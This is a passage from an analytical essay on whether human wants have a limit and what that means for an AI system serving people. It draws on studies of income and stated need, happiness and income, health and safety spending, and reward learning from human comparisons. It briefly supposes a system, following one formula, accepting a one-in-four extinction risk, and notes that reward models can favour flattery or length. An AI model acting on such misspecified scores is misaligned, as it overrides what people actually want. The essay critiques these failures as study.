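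It also works in the other direction, which is the one that matters for a system that supplies things. Suppose b is 0.6, and a woman with an income of $50,000 a year says her family needs at least $80,000. A system raises her income to $80,000. Once she has adjusted, she says the family needs $106,000. The system provides that, and the figure rises to $126,000, then $139,000, then $148,000. The increases get smaller, and the process ends at about $162,000, where her income matches what she says she needs.

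The end point depends heavily on b. It would be about $114,000 with the American estimate of 0.43, and about $5.5 million with a b of 0.9. If b were exactly 1, stated need would be a fixed multiple of income, so either nobody would have enough or everybody would. She would never reach an end point, because she would always need 1.6 times what she had.

If b is above 1, the two lines still cross, but the crossing is useless because need grows faster than income. People below that point would say they had enough, and people above it would say they did not. Anyone who started slightly above it would fall further behind with each increase in income. The method therefore depends on b being less than 1, and a system could catch up with its principals' idea of enough by supplying more only under the same condition.

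This bears on the claim that "enough" grows as a model of people improves. A crude model would record only the $80,000 the woman says she needs, while a model that included preference drift would predict that her figure would rise to $162,000. Greater accuracy raises the limit in her case, but the limit is still finite. In other cases, greater accuracy lowers it. A similar family on $500,000 a year would say it needed about $318,000, and the more accurate model would again predict $162,000.

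All this assumes that differences between richer and poorer people predict how one person's answer would change with income, and Russian surveys from the 1990s give reason for caution. Milanovic and Jovanovic analyzed 29 surveys from March 1993 to September 1996, in which about 80,000 Russians said what income a person needed for subsistence. Within the surveys, richer people named only slightly higher figures than poorer people, with an elasticity of about 0.14. But over the period, as real incomes fell by 14% to 20%, the average answer fell by more than half, from over 35,000 rubles a month to about 15,000 at constant prices. The elasticity with respect to median income over time was 1.5.

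One reason for the contrast is that the survey asked about people in general rather than the respondent's own family, which probably made answers depend less on personal income. Milanovic and Jovanovic had also expected Russians to lower their expectations as conditions failed to improve over time, whatever happened to their own incomes. Either way, the amount people say they need can fall as well as rise. Fewer people said they were poor by the end, even though more were living below a fixed poverty line.

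### The dispute over unmet wants

People can become more satisfied even as the minimum they call enough rises, because an elasticity below 1 leaves them with more and more to spare. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that this does not happen, because new wants replace old ones. He and his colleagues used a large American survey, conducted between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten desirable things, such as a vacation home, a second car, travel and nice clothes, they had and which they wanted. On average, people wanted about two more than they had. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, "the gap of unfulfilled wants remains the same".

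Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same survey using data from all 11,865 respondents and got a different result. About a third of people had no unmet wants, and those with higher incomes had fewer on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an essay on the dispute, Bain objects that Easterlin's studies used narrow subsets of the data, such as one age group in one year, without a clear reason. Bain also says that some of the studies used education as a stand-in for income, even though respondents had reported their incomes, and treated statistically insignificant results as significant.

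Bain had trouble getting the reanalysis published. By his account, reviewers objected that ten goods cannot include everything a person might want. He finds this unfair because Easterlin had used the same list. His complaint about a double standard is reasonable, but the objection weakens Bain and Bongiorno's conclusion more than Easterlin's. A rich person who owns all ten goods has no unmet wants on the list, even if they want a yacht. A short list will therefore make wants appear to run out as income rises, whether or not they do. If the gap had stayed constant despite this, that would have been fairly strong evidence for Easterlin.

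The two sides may also be answering different questions. Easterlin's claim is about what happens to people as their incomes grow. Comparing richer and poorer respondents tests this only indirectly, because the rich may differ in other ways, including how long they have had to acquire the things on the list. A better test would follow the same people for decades and let them name whatever they wanted.

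Bain and Bongiorno have evidence that does not depend on the ten goods. The survey asked people whether they wanted a lot of money and whether they wanted a job that paid much more than average, and only about half said yes to either. The proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so it was not fixed by human nature. But the questions were about people's idea of the good life, and someone whose idea of it does not include riches could still accept them if they were free.

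Bain also quotes a journal editor, an economist, who rejected the paper on the ground that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. Bain takes this as a sign of bad faith, given what introductory textbooks say about unlimited wants. More charitably, economists may assume non-satiation because it makes their models work over the range of incomes they study, but an AI system might take people well outside that range.

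### Whether satisfaction levels off

If more money stopped improving people's lives at some point, a well-informed AI system might stop there on their behalf. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness among Americans rose with income up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year and then flattened. For some years many people thought this was the point. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no plateau. He asked people through their smartphones how they felt at that moment, and their average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

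The two camps then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalyzed the smartphone data from 33,391 employed adults and concluded that happiness flattens above $100,000 only among the unhappiest 15% to 20%. Among the happiest 30%, it rises faster above that level than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this pattern because their yes-or-no questions about the previous day separated miserable people from everyone else but did not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

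Even the plateau among the unhappiest is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from their own data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a line with a bend fitted hardly better than a straight one.

The effect of income is small, however. Killingsworth and colleagues report a correlation of 0.09 between average happiness and the logarithm of income. In their data, median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, a roughly 17-fold difference in income. If the pattern continued, gaining another five points would take an income of about $4.2 million.

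Those studies measured how people feel from moment to moment. Killingsworth has since studied life satisfaction, people's overall judgment of their lives, among much wealthier people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* describes the 2024 study, in which he compared over 33,000 American workers with two groups of wealthy people from earlier research. Workers on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale and the wealthy close to 6. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

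Killingsworth cautions that this does not prove that money causes the satisfaction. Satisfied people may be better at getting rich, and surveys of the very rich tend to be small (one well-known study of people from the 1983 *Forbes* list had 49 respondents). But most of the evidence now contradicts the claim that satisfaction stops rising at an ordinary professional salary. In *Subjective well-being and income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) found no satiation point within countries or between them.

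A later study by Killingsworth, published in November 2025, found that higher earners were happier outside work but no happier while working, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work*. People with more income from others in their household were happier both at work and at leisure. Killingsworth suggests that such money brings the benefits of income without the strains of a demanding job. The same would presumably apply to money that an AI system earned, in which case today's figures understate how much people would gain from it.

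The Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given moment, but countries whose economies grow faster over the long run do not become happier faster. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends it with data from up to 123 countries. In Nigeria, for instance, income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. O'Connor also rejects the common view that growth raises happiness in poor countries until they reach some threshold, because the long-run trends are no steeper in poor countries than in rich ones.

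Critics dispute the paradox, and one of O'Connor's figures is weaker evidence for it than it seems. He writes that on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. Over that century, the extra growth would make a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and one point is a substantial gain on these surveys' scales of about ten points. But the other estimates are smaller, and many are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

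These findings can all be true. A system that made one person richer might make that person somewhat more satisfied, with no apparent plateau, but making everyone richer might raise satisfaction much less. The outcome depends on why people's standards rise.

### Adaptation, comparison and new necessities

People may get used to what they have. Psychologists call this *adaptation*, and it means that a person judges today's income against their own past income. The implication for an AI system depends on its goal. If the goal is to bring people up to the standard they set themselves, the system can finish, as long as the standard rises more slowly than the supply. But adaptation gives a system that aims to keep people feeling pleased a reason never to stop, because the pleasure from each improvement fades and only another improvement will restore it. Adaptation also makes stopping early less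 harmful than it seems, since people would in time get used to having less than the system could have given them.

*Comparison* with other people has a different effect. Kapteyn and colleagues built both processes into a single model, in which people judge an income by where it ranks among the incomes they have known, including their own in earlier years and those of the people they compare themselves with. Suppose a person's own past incomes and other people's incomes matter equally. If only one woman's income goes up by 10%, her idea of what she needs eventually goes up by about 5%, so she is better off by her own standard. She is no better off by that standard if everyone's income goes up by 10%, because her idea of what she needs eventually goes up by 10% too. This could explain why researchers find elasticities of about 0.4 to 0.7 when they compare individuals, while Rainwater found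 1.0 for a whole country over several decades.

Kapteyn and colleagues assumed, without trying to prove it, that need is entirely relative. Evidence from China suggests it is partly relative. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) studied 30,144 people in 162 counties and found that having more money and having more than others nearby were both linked to fewer negative emotions, but only having more than others was linked to more positive ones. This suggests that by making everyone richer, a system could relieve a good deal of distress but could not produce much joy.

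If people want to be ahead of others, no amount of production will satisfy all of them, and Keynes thought that needs of this sort might be insatiable. Two neighbors who each want the bigger house, and who each have a tireless AI system, could keep both systems building indefinitely. A single system serving the whole street would have no reason to start if it understood the neighbors well enough to predict that enlarging both houses would leave each of them as dissatisfied as before.

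The third process is a change in people's circumstances rather than their attitudes. In 1962 David Hamilton described how the automobile began in America as a plaything for the sons of the rich, then spread and changed how people lived until they could not manage without one. During the Second World War the government gave car owners a gasoline allowance so that they could get to work. Fisher quotes Hamilton's account to explain why poverty lines rise. A family without a car in 1960 was no greedier than a family without one in 1908, but it had a real problem that the earlier family did not, because jobs and shops had moved to where drivers could reach them. Something similar may happen with medical treatments, which is one reason to be careful about treating rising health spending as evidence that people's appetites have grown.

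When new goods become necessities, a system that supplies more can create needs that it then has to meet. The town's AI might give some residents household robots. If enough people had them, builders might start designing homes that only a robot could clean, and a resident who had never wanted one would then need it. Unlike adaptation, this effect would not fade if the resident waited, and it would reach even people who never compare themselves with others. It would also depend on what the system supplied. Cleaner water from the same tap doesn't change how people live, so it is much less likely than a car or a robot to make further purchases necessary.

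## Why wants for health and safety may have no ceiling

Most things money buys become less appealing as people get more of them. A third car adds less to a family's life than the first. But an extra year of life gives people more time to enjoy everything else, and a more comfortable life has more in it to enjoy. The best case for premise 3, that people's wants have no ceiling, starts from this difference.

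### Better years or more years

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, set out in 2007 to explain why the share of American resources going to health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. Their simplest model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age. If a person expects to live x years and gets utility u(c) from consuming c each year, their expected lifetime utility is

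x × u(c).

The person divides a yearly income y between consumption c and health spending h, so c + h = y. Health spending buys life expectancy x, where x = f(h).

Moving a dollar from consumption to health makes life slightly longer and each year of it slightly worse. Because lifetime utility is a product, the person should keep moving dollars until the percentage gain in years equals the percentage loss in utility per year. At that point

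h / c = ε_h / ε_c,

where ε_h is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%, and ε_c is the percentage by which a year's utility rises when consumption rises by 1%. If ε_c falls faster than ε_h as people get richer, health takes a growing share of their income.

For u(c), Hall and Jones use the standard formula with γ, which sets how quickly marginal utility falls, and add a constant b:

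u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The constant b matters here because the model sets the utility of being dead at zero, and a year of life has to be worth more than that. In most of economics, such a constant changes nothing because it raises the utility of every option equally. When γ is above 1, b is also the upper limit on the utility of a single year, however much the person consumes.

The inverse of ε_c is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts this at about six for the average American, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a year. The table starts from that figure and holds ε_h at 0.03, which gives a health share of about 15% at today's consumption, close to the actual share in 2000.

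| Consumption (today = 1) | Value of a year, γ = 0.5 | Value of a year, γ = 1 | Value of a year, γ = 2 | Health share, γ = 0.5 | Health share, γ = 1 | Health share, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 13 | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 27 | 11% | 18% | 45% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 69 | 9% | 20% | 67% |

If γ is 2, people who consume four times as much as people do today should spend almost half their income on staying alive, but if γ is 0.5, they should spend a smaller share than people do today.

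In the model, people want life more when the utility of consumption has an upper limit, as it does when γ = 2. This is surprising, because a limit on the want for goods might be expected to make people easier to satisfy. But a rich person's year is already nearly as good as it can be, so more goods can hardly improve it, and the only way left to gain much is to live longer. An AI system that learned that its principals were nearly sated with goods would therefore still have work to do, because it could infer that it should turn to medicine.

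### Toward a third of the economy

Hall and Jones then built a fuller version with 20 age groups and growing incomes. They took γ = 2 from research on saving, asset prices and labor supply, and they assumed that medical progress and spending together account for two-thirds of the fall in death rates from causes other than accidents and homicide. The best health share passes 30% by 2050 in most of their simulations, with a full range of 23% to 45%.

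These are estimates of what would be best for people, not forecasts of what they will do, but we can compare them with actual spending. Health spending was 5% of American GDP in 1960 and rose for half a century, then seemed to level off in the 2010s, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). HealthExec's *CMS projection* reports that official projections published in June 2026 show the share rising again, from 18.0% in 2024 to 20.6% in 2034. If it kept climbing at that pace, it would reach about 25% in 2050, near the bottom of Hall and Jones's range. Their measure runs a little higher than the official one because it leaves investment out of the total.

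Health's rising share of spending doesn't show that people are buying more years of life because they have become richer. *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, from the American budget research group CRFB, attributes the near-term increase to heavier use of care and to prescription drugs, and projects that health prices will rise faster than other prices for the rest of the decade. Hall and Jones respond to such explanations by pointing out that the share has risen in virtually every advanced country, despite very different ways of paying for care. They also concede that within the United States, people with higher incomes spend a smaller share of their income on health, though their model implies a larger one. Insurance may hide the effect, since insured patients pay little of the cost of their treatment.

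Health spending would stop rising if money could no longer buy extra years, as in Hall and Jones's example of a world in which nobody could live past 100 whatever doctors did. Without such a limit, the outcome depends on whether the appeal of more goods falls faster than the returns to medicine. Hall and Jones estimate that these returns fall with age. A 1% increase in health inputs improves the survival measure by 0.25% to 0.40% for the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.042% for the oldest. When they set γ at 1.01, medicine's returns fall faster than the appeal of goods, and the best health share declines.

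Life expectancy rises only a little even when health spending takes a larger share of the economy. It was 76.9 years in 2000, and in the simulations it reaches about 81.5 in 2050, with small differences between the scenarios with the highest and lowest spending. People can therefore spend a third of an economy on a want without coming much closer to satisfying it. An AI system that discovered better treatments would slow the fall in medicine's returns, which is the only factor in the model that restrains the growth of health spending's share.

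Hall and Jones also assume part of their conclusion. Their model multiplies years by utility per year, which makes the five-hundredth year as good as the fiftieth, so the want for life has no ceiling. They show that the result holds even if each added year is worth much less than the one before, provided that a 1% longer life always raises lifetime utility by the same percentage. It would fail if people really wanted to live only to 90 or 120, as many say in surveys. Years beyond that age would add nothing, and only the wish to be healthier before then would keep health spending up. That wish could be strong, since the model with quality of life added implied that a 65-year-old would give up 82% of her consumption to have a 20-year-old's health.

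### When growth becomes too dangerous

The same reasoning applies to safety, since an accident and a disease take away the same years. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, begins with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation can do research, which usually raises consumption by a fraction g but has a small probability π of killing everyone in that generation. Research is worthwhile as long as

g > π / (1 − π) × v(c),

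where v(c) is the value of a year of life in the table above. Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The generation should then stop once a year of life is worth about 20 years of consumption. At γ = 2 this happens when people are three times as rich as Americans are today. With log utility (γ = 1) they would have to be about a million times as rich, though they too would stop eventually. If γ is below 1, v(c) never rises enough to end the game when the odds are good to begin with.

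Wanting safety can mean wanting an AI system to do more of some things and less of others. Residents who care more about staying alive as they get richer would want the system to filter their water more thoroughly and to avoid any project that might poison the reservoir.

Research can also save lives, so Jones's fuller model has scientists choose between ideas for consumption and ideas for survival. Let β be the percentage fall in the death rate from a 1% increase in life-saving goods. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the best plan moves an ever larger fraction of scientists and workers into saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. If γ is lower, the best plan moves an ever larger fraction into consumption. Life still becomes more valuable relative to consumption as long as γ is at least 1, but deaths become rare faster than life gains value, so there is less and less to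 gain from preventing them.

Jones estimates β at 0.29 from trends in American mortality and health spending, but notes that this is probably too high because other things also reduced mortality. Estimates from his work with Hall range from 0.10 to 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. The dividing line for γ is therefore between 1.1 and 1.3. The estimate of γ from happiness surveys, 1.26, falls inside that range, so on that evidence safety and consumption are about equally likely to come to dominate. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. This is some evidence that safety would dominate, although, as Jones says, researchers may simply have followed the growth of health spending, whatever caused it.

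### Gambling lives for longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones applies this to AI. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. People should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). With log utility, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. Jones invented the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and the results are very sensitive to them. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold drops to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so even people with log utility should not start using it.

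He then considers a one-time gamble, taken when AI is first adopted. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting for each prize. Halving the death rate here means raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
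| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than fast growth does, because the utility of a single year has an upper limit. Longer life justifies far more risk, because people are risking years of life to gain years of life, and added years don't lose value as they accumulate. When the model gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption and a halved death rate exceeds 90%, even at γ = 3.

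Under this formula, the want for longer life outweighs caution about losing it, so an AI system that used it to model human wants would accept a one-in-four chance of ending humanity in order to double everyone's lifespan. That is some evidence that the formula describes people badly at such extremes. Jones points to a likely fault in the model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is worse.

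In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones combines this figure with guesses about the size of the risk from AI and how much of it spending could remove. Across 10 million simulations with different guesses, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, although it is zero in a third of them, where the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. These estimates leave out the welfare of future generations. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

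His central case also shows that people can place an enormous value on life without demanding perfect safety. It starts with a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which eliminates only two-thirds of the other half and leaves a risk of 0.67%. The people in the model would like to eliminate all of it, but they stop paying when the next reduction costs more than it is worth to them.

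### What people pay to avoid small risks

The $10 million figure is the *value of a statistical life*, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists usually estimate the rate from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay to reduce their risk.

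Measuring how the value of life changes with income directly tests the Hall and Jones model. In the model, the value of life must grow faster than income if γ is 1 or more, and should grow about twice as fast if γ is 2. Hall and Jones cite two studies that found roughly this pattern as countries grew richer, including one by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn on American workers between 1940 and 1980.

Most other estimates are much lower than Costa and Kahn's, which Viscusi and Masterman (2017) give as 1.5 to 1.7. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, they pooled 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages and job risks and found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1 elsewhere. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, by Masterman and Viscusi, found similar results from surveys, with elasticities of about 0.55 in richer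 countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to assume an elasticity of 1 and to check their results with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

If the true figure for rich countries is near 0.6, doubling income would raise the value of a life by only about half. The value of a life would then fall relative to income, and the share of income worth spending on it would tend to fall too, the opposite of what the model describes. However, the low estimates come mainly from comparing groups of people, while Costa and Kahn followed one country over time. Studies of the minimum income people say they need show a similar difference between comparisons of individuals and changes over decades. Changes over time are the relevant evidence for a system that makes everyone richer, but few studies measure them.

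Premise 3 depends on a weaker claim than the one Hall and Jones make. At an elasticity of 0.6, people who became a hundred times richer would pay about 16 times as much for the same small reduction in risk. That would be a smaller share of their income, but the estimates do not suggest any level of wealth at which people would stop caring about safety. The evidence fits the claim that people always prefer a little more safety, but it does not settle whether safety will crowd out other wants.

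### How safe is safe enough

The obvious objection is that all this evidence is about trade-offs. Someone who pays more for safety every year is still deciding each year how much to buy. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, call the value a "local" rate of exchange between risk and money, which means that it holds for small changes around the risks people now face. It can't be used to work out what people would pay to remove a risk entirely, let alone to show that they want somebody to keep trying to remove it.

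Surveys of acceptable risk support the objection up to a point. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group) or their spouses, about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, but they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, so they did not want every activity made as safe as possible. Peng Liu and colleagues later asked 499 people how safe self-driving cars would need to be. They concluded that people would tolerate such cars if they were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

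These answers are finite, but people gave them with today's dangers in mind. If road deaths fell a hundredfold, people might find the remaining deaths as shocking as they find the current ones, much as families who become richer name a higher minimum income. Nobody can tell from a single survey whether people would still want more safety after a hundredfold improvement.

Suppose contaminants in the town with the AI-run waterworks kill one resident a year, each new filter halves the remaining deaths, and a filter costs $1 million a year to run. If the residents value a life at $10 million, the first filter is worth $5 million a year, the second $2.5 million, the third $1.25 million and the fourth only $625,000, so the town should stop at three. If the residents grow richer and value a life at $20 million, they should buy only one more, even though their want for safety has no ceiling in this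 example.

The cheaper filters are, the more of them the town should install. If the system cut the cost of a filter to $1,000 a year, the town should install 13, which would leave about one death every 8,000 years. That is still a modest project, but only because each filter halves the deaths. If instead one filter left a death every two years, two filters a death every three years, three a death every four years, and so on, the same fall in cost would take the town from two filters to 99. If filters cost the residents nothing, the town would never have a reason to stop adding them in either case.

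The objection is right that studies of what people pay can't by themselves show that they want safety at any cost. But the proposed limit depends on prices and on how quickly precautions lose their effect, and a capable AI system would change both. It would also find other hazards once the water was clean. In Hall and Jones's model, protecting people from one cause of death makes it more worthwhile to protect them from the rest, because a resident no longer at risk from the water has more years of life to lose in a road accident.

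## What an AI system can learn about limits from human choices

Surveys and spending records describe people in general, but the town's AI system would have to learn what its own residents want. Much of its evidence would come from their choices. A system can predict people's choices very well without knowing whether their wants have a limit.

### From choices to scores

To train a language model on human feedback, developers usually show people two responses at a time and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. A reward model is thus a simple model of wants. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the standard way of connecting scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry formula:

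P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = r(A) − r(B).

Here P is the chance that a person chooses A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two.

The formula can infer more than a ranking from people's choices because people choose inconsistently, and it assumes they are less consistent when two options are closer in value. If the value of x units is r(x) = log(1 + x), the formula predicts that people choose one unit over none 67% of the time, but five units over four only 55% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn from choices that marginal utility falls.

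An AI system can learn from people's choices whether their wants have a limit only within the range of amounts they have compared. Suppose residents compare amounts of extra filtering between 0 and 5 units, and the score r(x) = x predicts their answers perfectly. A score that rises in the same way up to 6 units and then stays flat predicts the same answers, and so does one that rises to 6 and then drops by a point with each further unit.

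| Choice | r = x | r = min(x, 6) | r = min(x, 12 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit over 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 units over 3 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 units over 5 | almost 100% | 73% | almost 0% |
| 100 units over 50 | almost 100% | 50% | almost 0% |

All three scores fit the residents' answers about 0 to 5 filters equally well, no matter how many answers they give. At 100 filters, the scores are 100, 6 and −88. A system with the first score would keep installing filters as long as it could. One with the second would have no reason to go past 6, and one with the third would remove 94 filters if it found 100 in place. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that comparisons do not fully determine the score outside the range the data cover.

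Even a perfect set of scores would not show how much is enough. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, comparisons fix scores only up to a constant, so adding 1,000 to every score would not change any predicted choice. An instruction to stop at a score of 10 therefore means nothing until somebody connects that score to an outcome people find acceptable. The comparisons also have to be between different kinds of goods. If the residents only ever compare filters with filters and schools with schools, the system can't work out how many filters they would give up for a new classroom.

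### Evidence that could reveal a ceiling

The simplest remedy is to ask about larger amounts. If the residents have a ceiling at 6 units, they should split evenly between 50 units and 100. If their score is log(1 + x), 66% should choose 100, and a hundred answers would usually be enough to show the difference. But if their score is 1 − e^(−x), which always rises but never passes 1, then 10 units score within 0.00005 of 100 units, and it would take about eight billion answers to distinguish the preference for 100 over 10 from chance. Comparisons can therefore detect wants that keep growing substantially, but not the very faint preference for more that would satisfy premise 3.

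An even split is also hard to interpret. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses A is

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the real difference in value, β is how much attention the person gives it, and η covers habits such as picking the first option. Suppose the residents compare two water reports, one with a cancer risk of one in a million and the other with one in ten million. They may split evenly because the difference doesn't matter to them (Δ is zero) or because they don't notice it (β is zero). More answers of the same kind cannot help, because both explanations predict the same split.

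Inattention can even make wants appear to have a limit when they don't. Suppose the residents prefer more filtering, but the large plan, which has the most, is described in a long technical report that most of them skim. They choose the large plan over the medium one 60% of the time and over the small one 60% of the time, but they choose the medium plan over the small one 88% of the time. (The percentages follow an example of Xing's.) A majority prefers more filtering in every comparison. Yet if each comparison is equally common, the medium plan wins 128 of every 200 comparisons it appears in and the large plan only 120, so the medium plan gets the highest fitted score. If the residents compared the large and medium plans much more often than the other pairs, the large plan would have the highest score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no set of scores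 can reproduce people's choices, the best-fitting scores depend on which options the developers sampled.

Developers can easily lose ties, the responses that bear most directly on whether wants have a limit. Xing studied 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models' answers, and 31% were ties. The basic formula cannot represent ties, so Xing's main analysis left them out. Response times may help explain ties. In an older experiment that Xing reanalyzed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But that difference was easy to see. A resident who skims two water reports may answer quickly whether or not the difference between them matters.

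Refusing something free is stronger evidence of a limit than indifference is. A resident who turns down a free sixth filter either has enough or expects a drawback, such as noise or another week of digging, and the system could change the offer to find out which. Gambles can also provide evidence. A resident whose utility stops rising at 6 would refuse long shots at a larger amount that a resident whose utility rises in proportion to the amount would take, though a refusal may only reflect a dislike of risk.

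A decision to stop buying is most informative when the price changes. Someone who stops at 5 units may have reached the limit of what they want, or may find the next unit too expensive. If the price falls to a hundredth and they still stop at 5, a limit becomes much more likely, because someone who always wanted more would usually buy extra at that price. However, an AI system can't observe what people do when safety is almost free until it has made safety almost free.

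### Wants and mistakes

Inattention and random wavering are the only reasons considered so far why people's choices might differ from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allowed for any kind of error. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer can already predict this behavior perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. They point out that for any R, some planner produces exactly this behavior.

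Suppose a resident asks for five filters and then stops. Three different explanations predict these same requests. She may want five and pursue her wants sensibly. She may want as many as possible but give up too early, out of laziness or because she doesn't know that more would help. Or two might satisfy her, but anxiety drives her to ask for more.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work for inferring what people want from what they do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a full description of what the resident does, a few more lines of code can produce the explanation that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, or that she wants nothing and acts that way regardless. Any sensible explanation can also be turned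 into an absurd one of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the first two, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence for this step but don't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and note that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include thousands of details like that.

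An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. The observer cannot get these from observation alone. People seem to share many of them, since they usually understand one another. For example, they don't assume that a man who drops a glass wanted to break it. The resident who stops at five filters is a harder case, because contentment, thrift and laziness could each explain her choice, and people disagree about which of them are mistakes. Even if she accepted every filter from a supplier who never stopped offering them, an observer would have to decide whether she had wanted them all along or kept accepting them because they were offered, as people finish a bowl of nuts because it is on the table.

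This weakens premise 2, that a better model of wants tracks them more accurately, because a model can become much better at predicting when the residents stop asking without becoming any better at detecting whether they have had enough.

### Where a model is precise

In practice, a "precise" model usually means one that predicts choices well, which designers can measure. The three scores in the table are equally precise in this sense. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to tell when such an ambiguity matters. Any source of data leaves a group of reward functions that fit it equally well, often even with infinite data. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every function in the group leads to the same result.

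If the town can install only five filters, the best plan is to install all five, whether the residents' score is x, the number of filters, or min(x, 6). If the system can install a hundred, the first score favors installing all of them, while the second stops rising after six. A model that is precise enough for a weak system can therefore be useless to a more powerful one, even with the same error rate on the same test.

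More data of the same kind would improve the system's estimates between 0 and 5 units but not its estimate at 100. That estimate comes from the formula the designer chose, which may rule out a ceiling, as the economists' standard formula does, or build one in, as min(x, 6) does. A system that kept all three scores and acted only where they agreed would stop at 6 filters until it had better evidence.

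### Scores that favor more

Reward models can also treat more of something as better when people do not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, flattery, jargon or vagueness, using 100 questions per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

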